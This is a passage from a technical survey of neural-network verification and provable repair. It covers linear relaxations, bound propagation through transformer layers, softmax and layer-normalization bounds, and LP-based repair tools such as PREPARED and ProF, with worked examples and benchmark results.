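$$|t|\,s(Y)\le p\cdot Y,$$

which is a second-order cone constraint: the length of a linear expression must not exceed another linear expression. The acceptable weights form a convex set, and standard solvers can find the smallest repair in polynomial time, although the problem is no longer an LP.

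If $t$ is positive, the acceptable weights generally don't form a convex set. A sound restriction is still available, because the tangent to a convex function never rises above it. Taking the tangent at the original vector $Y_0$ gives

$$s(Y)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{s(Y_0)}\left(\varepsilon+\frac{CY_0\cdot Y}{d}\right).$$

Replacing $s(Y)$ with the right-hand side produces a linear constraint. Any weights that satisfy this constraint also satisfy the original requirement, but the constraint may exclude the smallest repair, or every repair.

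A small example shows both cases. Let $Y=(1,0,r)$, where the repair can change only $r$, and let $\varepsilon=0$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. Class A's score is the first normalized entry, and class B's score is always 1.3. At $r=-1$, class A scores 1.22, so class B wins. If A should win, then $t=-1.3$, and the cone constraint allows every $r$ from −0.657 to 0.397. The smallest repair raises $r$ from −1 to −0.657.

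Suppose $r$ starts at 0, where class A scores 1.41 and wins, but B should win. Then $t=1.3$, and the acceptable values form two separate ranges, below −0.657 and above 0.397. The tangent at $r=0$ allows only $r\ge2$, so the linear restriction requires a change five times as large as necessary. Solving again with a tangent at $r=2$ lowers the minimum $r$ to 0.77, and a third round lowers it to 0.49. Each round returns a valid repair, and the results approach 0.397.

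With more than two classes, each competing class has its own value of $t$, so a repair may need cone constraints for some and tangents for others. The result is exact if no $t$ is positive. Otherwise, it is sound but incomplete.

The argument works only if a linear head comes directly after the normalization. The effects of an edit to an earlier block would pass through further attention layers and GELUs, so multiplying by the divisor would no longer be enough. The argument also doesn't apply to BERT classifiers that have an extra dense layer and activation function before their last matrix.

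The argument also doesn't extend easily to regions. When $t$ is zero or negative, the acceptable vectors $Y$ form a convex set, so if the possible values of $Y$ formed a polytope with known corners, checking those corners would be enough. But in a transformer, $Y$ is a complicated function of the input, and its values over a region have no such corners. When $t$ is positive, checking corners would not be enough even if they were known. In the example, class B wins at $r=-1$ and $r=1$ but loses at $r=0$.

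### RMSNorm

*Elementwise Layer Normalization* (2025) names layer normalization and RMSNorm as the most widely used normalization layers today, especially in transformers. RMSNorm, which omits the centring, usually has no $\beta$ either:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d+\varepsilon}}.$$

RMSNorm and layer normalization have the same maximum slope, $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ when $\gamma=1$, but RMSNorm reaches it only at the zero vector, while layer normalization reaches it at every vector with equal entries. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, layer normalization maps (5, 5.001) to about (−0.16, 0.16) and (5.001, 5) to about (0.16, −0.16), while RMSNorm maps both to almost exactly (1, 1).

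Interval arithmetic also loses less precision, because there is no mean to subtract. In the earlier example, with $x_1$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and $x_2$ between −0.3 and −0.1, both squares are at least 0.01, so the divisor is at least 0.1. The first output is then bounded between 0.33 and 3, while its true range is 0.45 to 1.34. This advantage disappears if both intervals include zero. With $x_1$ between −0.1 and 0.3 and $x_2$ between −0.3 and 0.1, the upper bound rises to 95, although no output can exceed $\sqrt2$.

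RMSNorm makes the pointwise repair of $W_2$ easier. Without centring, the matrix $C$ drops out of the formulas. In a language model whose scores are simply $Wh$, there is no head bias, and without $\beta$ the constant $t$ equals $-m$, which is never positive. No tangents are needed, and a required lead of $m$ is exactly a cone constraint. If the correct token only has to score highest, by any margin, the requirement for each competing token is

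$$(\gamma\odot w)\cdot Y>0.$$

Dividing by a positive number cannot change which score is highest, so the normalization has no effect on this requirement. An LP can express the requirement exactly, except that a small positive constant must replace the zero because LPs don't allow strict inequalities. This also works with SwiGLU, since the last feed-forward matrix still multiplies known numbers, but not if the model normalizes the feed-forward output again before adding it to the running sum.

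The LP may still be very large. For each listed input, it has one inequality for each of the other tokens in the vocabulary. With vectors of 768 entries and a feed-forward layer four times as wide, $W_2$ has about 2.4 million unknown weights.

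## Bounding a whole transformer with linear relaxations

Each relaxation described so far bounds a single operation, but a guarantee over a region of inputs requires bounds on the network's final scores. Bound propagation computes these by combining the relaxations layer by layer. For a network with known weights, it returns a range that provably contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the region. If the lower bound on the logit gap is positive, the prediction is the same everywhere in the region.

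### Intervals, linear bounds and zonotopes

The small network that Ma and colleagues used to illustrate loose bounds also shows how the main methods differ. Its inputs are $x_1$ between 0 and 8 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$y=1-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\qquad z_1=x_1+6x_2,\quad z_2=x_1-6x_2.$$

Interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, gives a lower bound of −1.8 for $y$, although the true minimum is −0.6.

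CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) use linear bounds instead and work backwards from the output. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −6 and 14, and on that range the chord $0.7z+4.2$ lies above ReLU. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

$$y\;\ge\;1-0.1(0.7z_1+4.2)-0.1(0.7z_2+4.2)\;=\;0.16-0.14x_1.$$

The terms in $x_2$ cancel, and the lowest value, at $x_1=8$, is −0.96. This proves the requirement $y\ge-1$, which the interval bound could not prove.

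In a deeper network, the substitution continues layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Before choosing a line for a neuron, the method computes that neuron's input range with a separate backward pass starting at the neuron. The computation therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

A zonotope describes every quantity as a fixed center plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, presented DeepZ, a verifier of this kind for networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations. In the example, $x_1=4+4e_1$ and $x_2=e_2$, so $z_1=4+4e_1+6e_2$. Each ReLU introduces a new symbol for its relaxation error:

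$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)=4.9+2.8e_1+4.2e_2+2.1e_3,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)=4.9+2.8e_1-4.2e_2+2.1e_4.$$

The $e_2$ terms cancel in $y$, which leaves $0.02-0.56e_1-0.21e_3-0.21e_4$. The minimum is again −0.96. A zonotope needs only one pass from input to output, but its upper and lower lines for each neuron must be parallel, while backward bounds can give the two lines different slopes.

Linear bounds can also be propagated forwards, storing two linear functions of the input for each neuron, an upper and a lower bound. This takes little compute, but relaxation errors no longer cancel. Let $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with both inputs between −1 and 1. If the next layer computes $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_1-h_2$, and the output is $p-q$, then the output equals $2h_2$ and is at most 2. A forward method uses the upper line of $h_1$ to bound $p$ and the lower line to bound $q$.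 These lines don't cancel when $q$ is subtracted from $p$, so the bound rises to 3. The backward method cancels $h_1$ before relaxing the ReLUs, so its bound is 2.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

Interval arithmetic loses precision even in linear layers. Suppose a layer maps $(a,b)$ to $(a+b,\,a-b)$. Two such layers give $(2a,2b)$, so the true width of each range doubles, but the width computed by interval arithmetic quadruples. Ten such layers multiply the true width by 32 and the computed width by 1,024.

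Linear bounds and zonotopes are exact on these layers, so their errors come from the nonlinear operations. The errors compound because a loose bound gives the next operation a wider input range, which loosens its relaxation too. Products are especially sensitive to this. For a score that adds up 64 products, an uncertainty of 0.1 in each query and key entry left a gap of 0.04. If looseness in earlier layers doubles the uncertainty to 0.2, the gap quadruples to 0.16.

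Shi and colleagues measured the effect in 2020 with the first verifier for transformers. They used their sentiment classifiers that had the altered layer normalization, ReLU and up to three layers. The table shows how far, in Euclidean distance, one word vector could move with the verifier still guaranteeing that the classifier's answer would not change. Each figure is an average over ten test sentences of at most 32 words.

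| Layers | Yelp, intervals | Yelp, linear bounds | SST, intervals | SST, linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | 0.454 |
| 2 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | $3.8\times10^{-7}$ | 0.315 |
| 3 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ | 0.173 |

Each extra layer reduced the interval result by a factor of at least 300, but the linear result by a factor of only 1.4 to 3.2. As layers were added, the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer stayed between 1.0 and 1.1 on Yelp and fell only from 0.66 to 0.59 on SST. Most of the decline in the table therefore seems to come from looser bounds rather than more fragile models. However, a vector that corresponds to no word might change the answer at a shorter distance, so the bounds may be somewhat tighter than this comparison suggests.

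### Forward through attention, backward elsewhere

A purely backward method requires a lot of computation for a transformer because attention makes every position depend on every other. With $m$ layers of operations and $n$ positions, it must compute on the order of $m^2n^2$ coefficient matrices. Shi and colleagues use forward bounds inside attention, written as functions of only the words that may change, and backward bounds everywhere else. When few words can change, this reduces the number of matrices to the order of $m^2n$.

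On smaller models, again with one word vector moved, forward bounds alone certified an average distance of 0.599 on Yelp in 12 seconds. Backward bounds certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and combining the two certified 0.946 in 26 seconds.

Their bounds on softmax are looser. The method bounds the exponentials, then their sum, then the reciprocal of the sum, and then the product of each exponential and that reciprocal. The lower line for each exponential has to stay positive because the method later divides by their sum. If a score lies between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint has a value of −7.4 at a score of 0, so the method moves the point of tangency from 2 down to 0.99. The new line is positive over the whole range, but at a score of 4 it reaches only 10.8, while the exponential is 54.6.

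In 2020, Shi and colleagues considered large pre-trained models such as BERT too difficult to verify tightly.

Bonaert and colleagues replaced the linear bounds with zonotopes in 2021 and reported the 28-fold increase in certified distance mentioned earlier. Their verifier, DeepT, uses a new kind of zonotope that can represent a limit on the total distance a word vector moves. Suppose a neuron changes by $3e_1+4e_2$, and the vector $(e_1,e_2)$ has length at most 1. The neuron can then change by at most 5. An ordinary zonotope limits $e_1$ and $e_2$ separately, so it allows a change of 7.

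DeepT also certified classifiers against attacks that can replace every word in a long text with a synonym. Twenty words with four options each produce about a trillion sentences, but one zonotope can cover them all. Bonaert and colleagues reported a high success rate on texts for which checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### How much softmax contributes

Later verifiers treated softmax as a single function. Wei and colleagues derived curved bounds for it in 2023. One way to obtain such a bound starts from the logarithm of an attention weight,

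$$\log\alpha_j=s_j-\log\sum_k e^{s_k},$$

which is concave in the scores. Since $\alpha_j$ is the exponential of this quantity, a chord above the exponential gives a concave upper bound on the weight. Any tangent plane to that bound is then a valid linear bound. In 2024, *GaLileo* introduced a general method for finding linear bounds on functions of several inputs, and applied it to softmax.

These methods bound the attention weights without considering the values that the head uses them to average. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, May 2026) instead computes the exact minimum of that weighted average over the score intervals. It shows that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval: the upper end for the positions with the smallest values, and the lower end for the rest. For $K$ positions, this leaves $K+1$ combinations to check instead of $2^K$.

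Suppose three positions hold the values 0, 1 and 3, and each score lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The table lists the four candidates.

| Positions with the highest score | Head's output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.333 |
| Value 0 | 0.848 |
| Values 0 and 1 | 0.888 |
| All three | 1.333 |

The exact minimum is 0.848. In the earlier example, where both values were 10 and interval arithmetic allowed outputs from 5.4 to 14.6, every candidate equals 10, so the method's bound is exactly 10.

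No sound method that uses only the values and the score intervals can give a tighter bound than the exact solution. In tests on synthetic attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured the gap between the proven bound and the worst output that an attack could find. Replacing Wei and colleagues' bounds with the exact solution reduced this gap by 13% with 4 positions and by 20% with 128. The rest of the gap therefore comes from the score intervals, the bounds on the values, or attacks that missed the true worst case.

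The improvement was much larger on some trained models. The next table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier could certify for small attention models that process handwritten digits as a sequence of patches.

| Task | Largest pixel change | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
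| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The results were weaker for a full block with a residual connection and a feed-forward layer, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. The model classified 70.8% of the images correctly. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images, and taking the better of CROWN and the exact method raised this to 14.0%.

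On selected small attention blocks, the exact softmax method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds, and a verifier that splits the problem into parts took 268 to 395 seconds. In one setting, the exact method certified 62.5% of the cases, while the splitting verifier certified 50.0% within its ten-minute limit. α-CROWN did better than the exact method on one block with a residual connection. All these models have a single block, so the experiments don't show how the exact method would perform in a deep transformer with layer normalization.

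### Mixing the planes around a product

Better bounds on products have helped deeper models. Two planes lie below each query–key product and two lie above it, and Shi and colleagues always use the same one of each pair. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed mixing them. If $A$ and $B$ are valid lower bounds, so is

$$(1-\alpha)A+\alpha B\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The best mixture depends on what the network does next. In the earlier example of a position that attends to itself, the score is $x^2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, and the two lower planes become $-2x-1$ and $2x-1$. If a later layer adds $x$ to the score, the output is $x^2+x$, which has a true minimum of −0.25. The first plane gives a lower bound of −2 and the second gives −4. With $\alpha=0.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound improves to −1.

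Liu and colleagues obtain these mixtures by writing the better of the two planes as $A+\mathrm{ReLU}(B-A)$, which lets them apply existing methods for relaxing ReLU. A fast version chooses one plane for each product by a simple rule, while a slower version adjusts every $\alpha$ by gradient descent to raise the bound on the logit gap.

They tested sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. All used ReLU. With one layer, both versions certified about the same distance as Shi and colleagues' verifier. With six layers, the fast version certified up to 1.8 times the distance and the slow version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The fast version sometimes did worse than the original verifier.

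| Model, SST | Shi and colleagues | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.1 s | 1.8 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11 s | 13 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

The gains from mixing planes and from tighter softmax bounds add up, but on a shallower model both were small. Liu and colleagues compared lower bounds on the logit gap at a fixed distance for the three-layer SST model. On average, Wei and colleagues' softmax bounds raised the lower bound by 1.2%, mixing the planes raised it by 0.5%, and using both raised it by 1.6%.

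A larger certified distance is also not always useful for text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word vector may contain few meaningful words. DeepT's synonym test avoids this problem because its regions contain specific replacement words.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Some looseness remains however well a method chooses its lines. In the ReLU example, the linear bound was −0.96 and the true minimum was −0.6. The chord is the lowest concave function above ReLU on the range from −6 to 14, so no better upper bound exists for either neuron alone. At $x_1=8$ and $x_2=0$, both neurons receive 8, but the relaxation allows each to output 9.8. So even a linear program that includes every valid line for each neuron separately returns −0.96.

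Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They solved the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation exactly for a range of ReLU networks and found that it did little to close the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could achieve.

Considering the neurons together overcomes the barrier in the example. When both are on, their outputs add to $2x_1$, which is at most 16. When only one is on, its output is at most 14. The sum therefore never exceeds 16, and the minimum of $y$ is exactly −0.6. But the number of on-off combinations can double with each added neuron, so verifiers can't check them all in a large network.

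Products have a similar barrier. In the example with $x^2+x$, both lower planes for the product equal −1 at $x=0$, so no mixture of them can raise the bound above −1. A relaxation that treats the query and key as independent must include the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose products are both −1. If the relaxation is convex, it must also include their average, where the query and key are both 0 and the product is −1.

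*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves a more general result about relaxing one operation at a time. It concerns the part of a function that remains after subtracting its tangent at the original input. For example, if the vector $(a,b)$ has a length of at most 1, the maximum of $a^2+b^2$ is 1. A verifier that bounds each square separately gets 2, because it has to allow $a^2=1$ and $b^2=1$ together.

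The error grows with the number of dimensions. When the input can move a fixed distance in any direction, bounding each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates separately overestimates the part of layer normalization's variance that remains after subtracting the tangent by a factor of 767. Adjusting the slopes, as α-CROWN does, cannot remove this error. In GPT-2's blocks, CROWN's bounds on the remainder were looser than the predicted minimum by only a small factor, so better slopes would not have helped much there.

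Ataei's alternative handles all the operations of an attention head together in a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time. The matrix has an entry for each product of two varying quantities, so the method can relate the attention weights to the values they multiply. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

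These bounds cover one head at a time and are slow to compute. Bounding a head that attends to 5 tokens took a median of 22 seconds, and bounding one that attends to 13 tokens took 382 seconds. The bounds were also much looser over larger regions. When each normalized token could move by 0.1% of its length, the error was at most 10% of the output's possible range in every case, and at most 1% in just over half. When tokens could move by 1%, the error was at most 10% in only 37% of cases.

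### What no fast method can remove

Even relaxing a whole head at once has a limit for larger regions. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard when the query token and one other token can each vary within a box, even if the values are fixed. Unless P = NP, there is also no polynomial-time method that can bound the output to within 0.5% of its possible range for every head whose query–key score can vary over a range between 1.12 and 2 wide.

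The difficulty comes from the product of a changing query and a changing key. If the query is fixed, an exact method finds the worst case in polynomial time. On GPT-2, it took a median of 0.13 seconds per head. The problem is also tractable if each token has only a short list of possible values, such as the vectors of its synonyms, because the method can try each possible query in turn.

Splitting the region can still reduce the error, but it takes more computation. Ataei divided the score ranges of GPT-2's heads for one prompt, with token vectors moving by up to 1% of their length. After 24 semidefinite programs per head, the median gap between the proven bound and the worst output found fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range.

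### Why these bounds do not find a repair

All of these methods assume that the weights are known. To see why this matters for repair, replace the 6 in the small ReLU network with an unknown weight $w$, which can be zero or positive:

$$z_1=x_1+wx_2,\qquad z_2=x_1-wx_2.$$

Both neurons now have an input range from $-w$ to $8+w$, so the slope of the chord is $(8+w)/(8+2w)$. The backward method gives

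$$y\;\ge\;1-0.2\,\frac{(8+w)^2}{8+2w}.$$

An LP cannot use this bound because the bound squares the unknown weight and divides by an expression containing that weight. In a deeper network, the bound also multiplies the unknown weights by slopes that depend on them, and a change of sign can switch a neuron from its upper line to its lower one.

A verifier can still check a value of $w$ another method proposes. For $w=6$ the formula gives −0.96, which proves that $y\ge-1$. For $w=7$ it gives −1.05, so the verifier rejects the edit, although the true minimum is still −0.6. Gradient descent could adjust the weights to improve the bound, but, like fine-tuning, it might never reach a network that passes.

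Bound propagation can also be the first step in a region repair that edits only the later layers. The earlier layers keep their known weights, so a verifier can bound every input to the first edited layer. For example, if a repair of the small network changes only the two output weights, both hidden neurons still produce values between 0 and 14. Another method must then turn these ranges into constraints on the new weights.

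## Parametric linear relaxation, with the weights as unknowns

A verifier needs the range of a neuron's input before it can choose lines that enclose the activation function, but in a repair this range depends on the unknown weights. If a weight can take any value, so can the neuron's input, and lines that enclose the function over an unlimited range are too loose to prove anything. Tao and Thakur's 2024 tool, PREPARED, addresses this by making the bounds unknowns of the LP and linking them to the new weights with linear inequalities. They call this technique parametric linear relaxation.

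### Bounds that move with the weights

Suppose an input $x$ lies between 1 and 3, and an unknown weight $w$ multiplies it. The largest possible product is $3w$ if $w$ is positive and $w$ if $w$ is negative, so it is always the larger of $w$ and $3w$. An LP can represent this with a new unknown $\overline V$ and two inequalities, $\overline V\ge w$ and $\overline V\ge 3w$. Any $\overline V$ that satisfies both is a valid upper bound on the product, whatever the value of $w$.

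The first edited layer uses this idea for every weight. If its inputs $x_i$ lie between known numbers $l_i$ and $u_i$, the upper bound on its $j$-th output is

$$\overline z_j=\sum_i\overline V_{ji}+b_j,\qquad \overline V_{ji}\ge W_{ji}l_i,\qquad \overline V_{ji}\ge W_{ji}u_i,$$

and the lower bound is

$$\underline z_j=\sum_i\underline V_{ji}+b_j,\qquad \underline V_{ji}\le W_{ji}l_i,\qquad \underline V_{ji}\le W_{ji}u_i.$$

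These constraints are exact for a single output whose inputs vary independently, because the tightest $\overline z_j$ and $\underline z_j$ they allow are the output's true maximum and minimum.

A ReLU that receives a value between $\underline z$ and $\overline z$ gets the constraints

$$\overline h\ge\overline z,\qquad \overline h\ge 0,\qquad \underline h=c\,\underline z,$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The upper bound is exact. The exact lower bound would be the larger of $\underline z$ and 0, but that would require the condition "$\underline h\le\underline z$ or $\underline h\le0$", and an LP cannot express "or". The line $c\,\underline z$ is a safe substitute because it never exceeds the larger of the two. It is exact with $c=1$ if the neuron stays on, and with $c=0$ if the neuron's input can be zero or negative.

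The bounds $\underline h$ and $\overline h$ passed to the next layer are unknowns, so multiplying them by unknown weights would produce bilinear terms. PREPARED therefore freezes the weights of all later layers and lets only their biases change. A frozen positive weight $W_{ji}$ adds $W_{ji}\overline h_i$ to the upper bound and $W_{ji}\underline h_i$ to the lower bound, and a negative weight swaps $\underline h_i$ and $\overline h_i$.

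### An example with one weight

Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $w=3$, and require $y\le4$ for every $x$ from −1 to 2. The constraints are

$$\overline z\ge -w,\qquad \overline z\ge 2w,\qquad \overline h\ge\overline z,\qquad \overline h\ge0,\qquad \overline h\le4.$$

The constraints allow every $w$ from −4 to 2, exactly the weights that meet the requirement. The smallest repair lowers $w$ from 3 to 2. The ReLU switches on at $x=0$, inside the input region. APRNN would not have allowed this, because it forces the network to be linear on the whole region.

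The choice of $c$ matters when the requirement is a lower limit. Suppose $w=0.5$, $x$ lies between 1 and 2, and $y$ must be at least 1. The true condition is $w\ge1$. The LP requires $c\,\underline z\ge1$ with $\underline z\le w$ and $\underline z\le2w$. With $c=1$, it correctly gives $w=1$. With $c=0.5$, it raises $w$ to 2, a change of 1.5 when 0.5 is enough. With $c=0$, it finds no repair.

### From one layer to a network

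PREPARED first uses a verifier, such as DeepPoly, to bound the inputs to the first edited layer over the whole region. The frozen layers before it affect the LP only through these bounds. The method never lists vertices, so a box in which all 784 pixels of an image vary needs 784 pairs of bounds instead of $2^{784}$ vertices.

The size of the LP still depends on the edited layers. Tao and Thakur count $4mn+2n$ constraints for a first edited layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs. For a feed-forward matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, that is about 9.4 million constraints for every region in the repair set.

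The final constraints require the output bounds to lie inside the acceptable set. For a classifier, the lower bound on the correct class's score must exceed the upper bound on every other score. Comparing separate bounds adds an avoidable error, because the scores usually rise and fall together. If one score is $h+1$ and the other is $h$, with $h$ between 0 and 14, the first always leads by 1, but the separate bounds are 1 to 15 and 0 to 14, so they don't prove that it leads. Subtracting one row of the final matrix from the other before computing the bounds removes this error, and the result is still linear in the unknowns.

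Tao and Thakur also derive constraints for three curved activation functions: tanh, sigmoid and ELU. For the upper bound on tanh, they take a line that touches the curve at a point to the right of zero and crosses it again on the left. The line that touches at 0.5 crosses again near −1.11, which gives

$$\overline h\ge-0.804,\qquad \overline h\ge0.786\,\overline z+0.069.$$

The first inequality covers inputs to the left of the crossing and the second covers the rest. If $\overline z=2$, the second inequality requires $\overline h\ge1.64$, although tanh never exceeds 1. Capping the bound at 1 would again require an "or". The lower bound for tanh mirrors the upper one, and sigmoid works the same way.

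ELU returns $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x-1)$ for negative ones. Its upper bound is the same as ReLU's, and its lower bound is a tangent. The published proof requires only that $\alpha$ be positive, but it relies on ELU being convex, which is true only if $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $\alpha=2$, the tangent at $x=-0.1$ reaches about 1.8 at $x=1$, above ELU's value of 1.

### Results on verification benchmarks

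Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Each network comes with properties it should satisfy. In 423 cases the task was to repair one violated property within ten minutes, and in 66 cases it was to make a network satisfy all its properties within an hour.

No efficient method for the general problem existed, so the paper builds two baselines. Each searches for inputs that violate the property, edits the network to correct its outputs on them, and calls a verifier when it finds no more violations. One baseline edits the network with DL2, which adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. The other uses APRNN's pointwise repair.

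| Task | Cases | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All properties, ACAS Xu | 42 | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| All properties, other networks | 24 | 20 | 7 | 8 |

PREPARED took at most 45 seconds for a single property and usually less than 10. Most of the cases with all properties involved ACAS Xu, the small collision-avoidance network, on which the baselines did almost as well, but the difference was much larger on the other networks. PREPARED's four failures were one of three reinforcement-learning cases and all three cases from the collins_rul_cnn benchmark.

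The perfect score on single properties is less impressive than it looks, because a repair almost always exists. Setting the last layer's weights to zero and its biases to any acceptable output satisfies the property, but the resulting network is useless because it gives the same output for every input. This network also satisfies PREPARED's constraints if no parameter has to change by more than 10, the limit Tao and Thakur set. The LP minimizes the change, so its repairs should do less damage, but the competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy. Repairing all properties together is a better test, since a constant output may not satisfy every one.

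Tao and Thakur did measure accuracy in two other experiments, where they made image classifiers locally robust around 50 foggy photographs that the networks had misclassified. PREPARED succeeded on all 50 in each experiment. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.9% to 28.2% on TinyImageNet, a harder collection with more classes.

The experiments used 12 of the competition's 15 benchmarks. Two were left out because the software did not yet support sigmoid, although formulas for it had been published. The third omitted benchmark used VGG16, a large image classifier, and the verifier ran out of memory while computing bounds for its intermediate layers. Freezing a long prefix keeps the LP small, but a verifier still has to bound that prefix.

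### Replacing the box with linear bounds

PREPARED passes only a lower and an upper bound from one layer to the next, so it loses information about how neurons vary together. Ma and colleagues reduced the resulting error in 2026 with ProF, a fairness repair tool that edits only the last layer's weights and bias, after a preparatory round of training.

Their example is the small network from earlier, $y=1-0.1h_1-0.1h_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 8 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The input $x_1$ is a protected attribute, such as age, and the sign of $y$ determines the decision. The network accepts the applicant (4, 0) with a score of 0.2 but rejects (8, 1) with a score of −0.6. The repair must make $y\ge0$ everywhere in the region.

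Ma and colleagues first describe a simple method that uses the same endpoint constraints as PREPARED. It protects against both neurons reaching 14 at once, which never happens. ProF instead keeps the linear bounds

$$h_1\le0.7(x_1+6x_2)+4.2,\qquad h_2\le0.7(x_1-6x_2)+4.2.$$

The difficulty is that the worst values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ now depend on the unknown output weights. Linear-programming duality solves this by turning the search for the worst case into a search for a proof. Write both output weights as $-a$, with $a$ positive. Multiply each of the two bounds by $a$, multiply $x_1\le8$ by $1.4a$, and add the results. The terms in $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel, leaving

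$$a h_1+a h_2\le19.6a.$$

The multipliers $a$, $a$ and $1.4a$ form the proof, and the requirement becomes $19.6a\le1$. In general, the multipliers are extra unknowns that must satisfy linear equations involving the new weights, so the solver can find the weights and the proof together.

| Bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ | New output weights | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.036 each | 0.129 |
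| Linear bounds | −0.051 each | 0.098 |
| Exact | −0.0625 each | 0.075 |

Ma and colleagues prove that the linear bounds never require a larger change than the intervals do. Both methods require similar applicants to receive the same decision, but neither specifies which decision is correct. For each applicant in the repair set, the solver must therefore choose between "all scores at least zero" and "all scores below zero". This choice makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program, an LP in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Such programs are NP-hard in general, but ProF needs only one yes-or-no variable per applicant. If the user fixed each decision in advance, an ordinary LP would be enough.

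The preparatory training uses gradient descent to shrink the intervals that enter the last layer. It gives no guarantee, but it makes the final repair easier.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four standard datasets about income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending, with 100 people in each repair set. Before repair, an average of 9.2% of them had a similar counterpart who received a different decision. ProF reduced this to zero, while the best of three methods without guarantees left 2.8%. Across the full datasets, which the guarantee does not cover, the rate fell from 10.6% to 0.4%. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 3.3 points for the other methods. A repair took 18 seconds on average. Using intervals instead of linear bounds led to larger changes and lower accuracy.

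ProF's last step needs only linear bounds on the values that enter the final layer. A verifier for transformers could supply these bounds, so the same linear program could repair a transformer's last weight matrix. However, Ma and colleagues tested ProF only on networks for tabular data.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) uses preimages, the sets of values that a function maps to a given set of outputs. In their 2025 work on gradients, Tao and Thakur allow the frozen prefix to have any differentiable design, including a language model, but the layers they edit must form an ordinary ReLU network. They suggest adapting PREPARED to extend that work from listed inputs to regions.

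### A relaxation for GELU

PREPARED has no constraints for GELU, softmax or layer normalization. The rest of this section derives some from the formulas above. They are not part of any published tool, and no experiments support them.

GELU turns out to be the easiest. It never exceeds ReLU and never falls more than 0.17 below it, so the ReLU constraints need only a small correction:

$$\overline h\ge0,\qquad \overline h\ge\overline z,\qquad \underline h=c\,\underline z-0.17,\qquad 0\le c\le1.$$

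These bounds are valid for inputs of any size, so they don't depend on how far the weights move.

The correction can often be smaller. For slopes between 0 and 1, Kern and colleagues' shifting method works for GELU on the whole number line, not only on a known interval. The required offset is the largest value of $cz-\mathrm{GELU}(z)$ over all $z$.

| Slope $c$ | Offset needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 |
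| 0.25 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.170 |

In the one-weight example, suppose GELU replaces ReLU and the output must be at least 1 for $x$ between 1 and 2. This requires $w$ to be at least about 1.145. With $c=1$ the LP requires 1.17, which is nearly exact. With $c=0.5$ it requires 2, because the line has no offset but rises too slowly. As with ReLU, a poor choice of slope adds more error than the curvature does.

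But in a wide layer, the small errors add up. A neuron whose input is exactly −0.75 outputs −0.17, but even with the best slope, the constraints allow anything from −0.17 to 0. If 1,000 such neurons feed the next layer through weights of size 0.02, they widen the range of each neuron in that layer by 3.4, even if the input region is a single point.

### Attention after an edited layer

Suppose the edited layer comes before an attention layer. The edit then changes both queries and keys, and each has a range whose ends are unknowns of the LP. If all the entries are positive, the upper bound $\overline s$ on a single query–key product must satisfy

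$$\overline s\ge\overline q\,\overline k.$$

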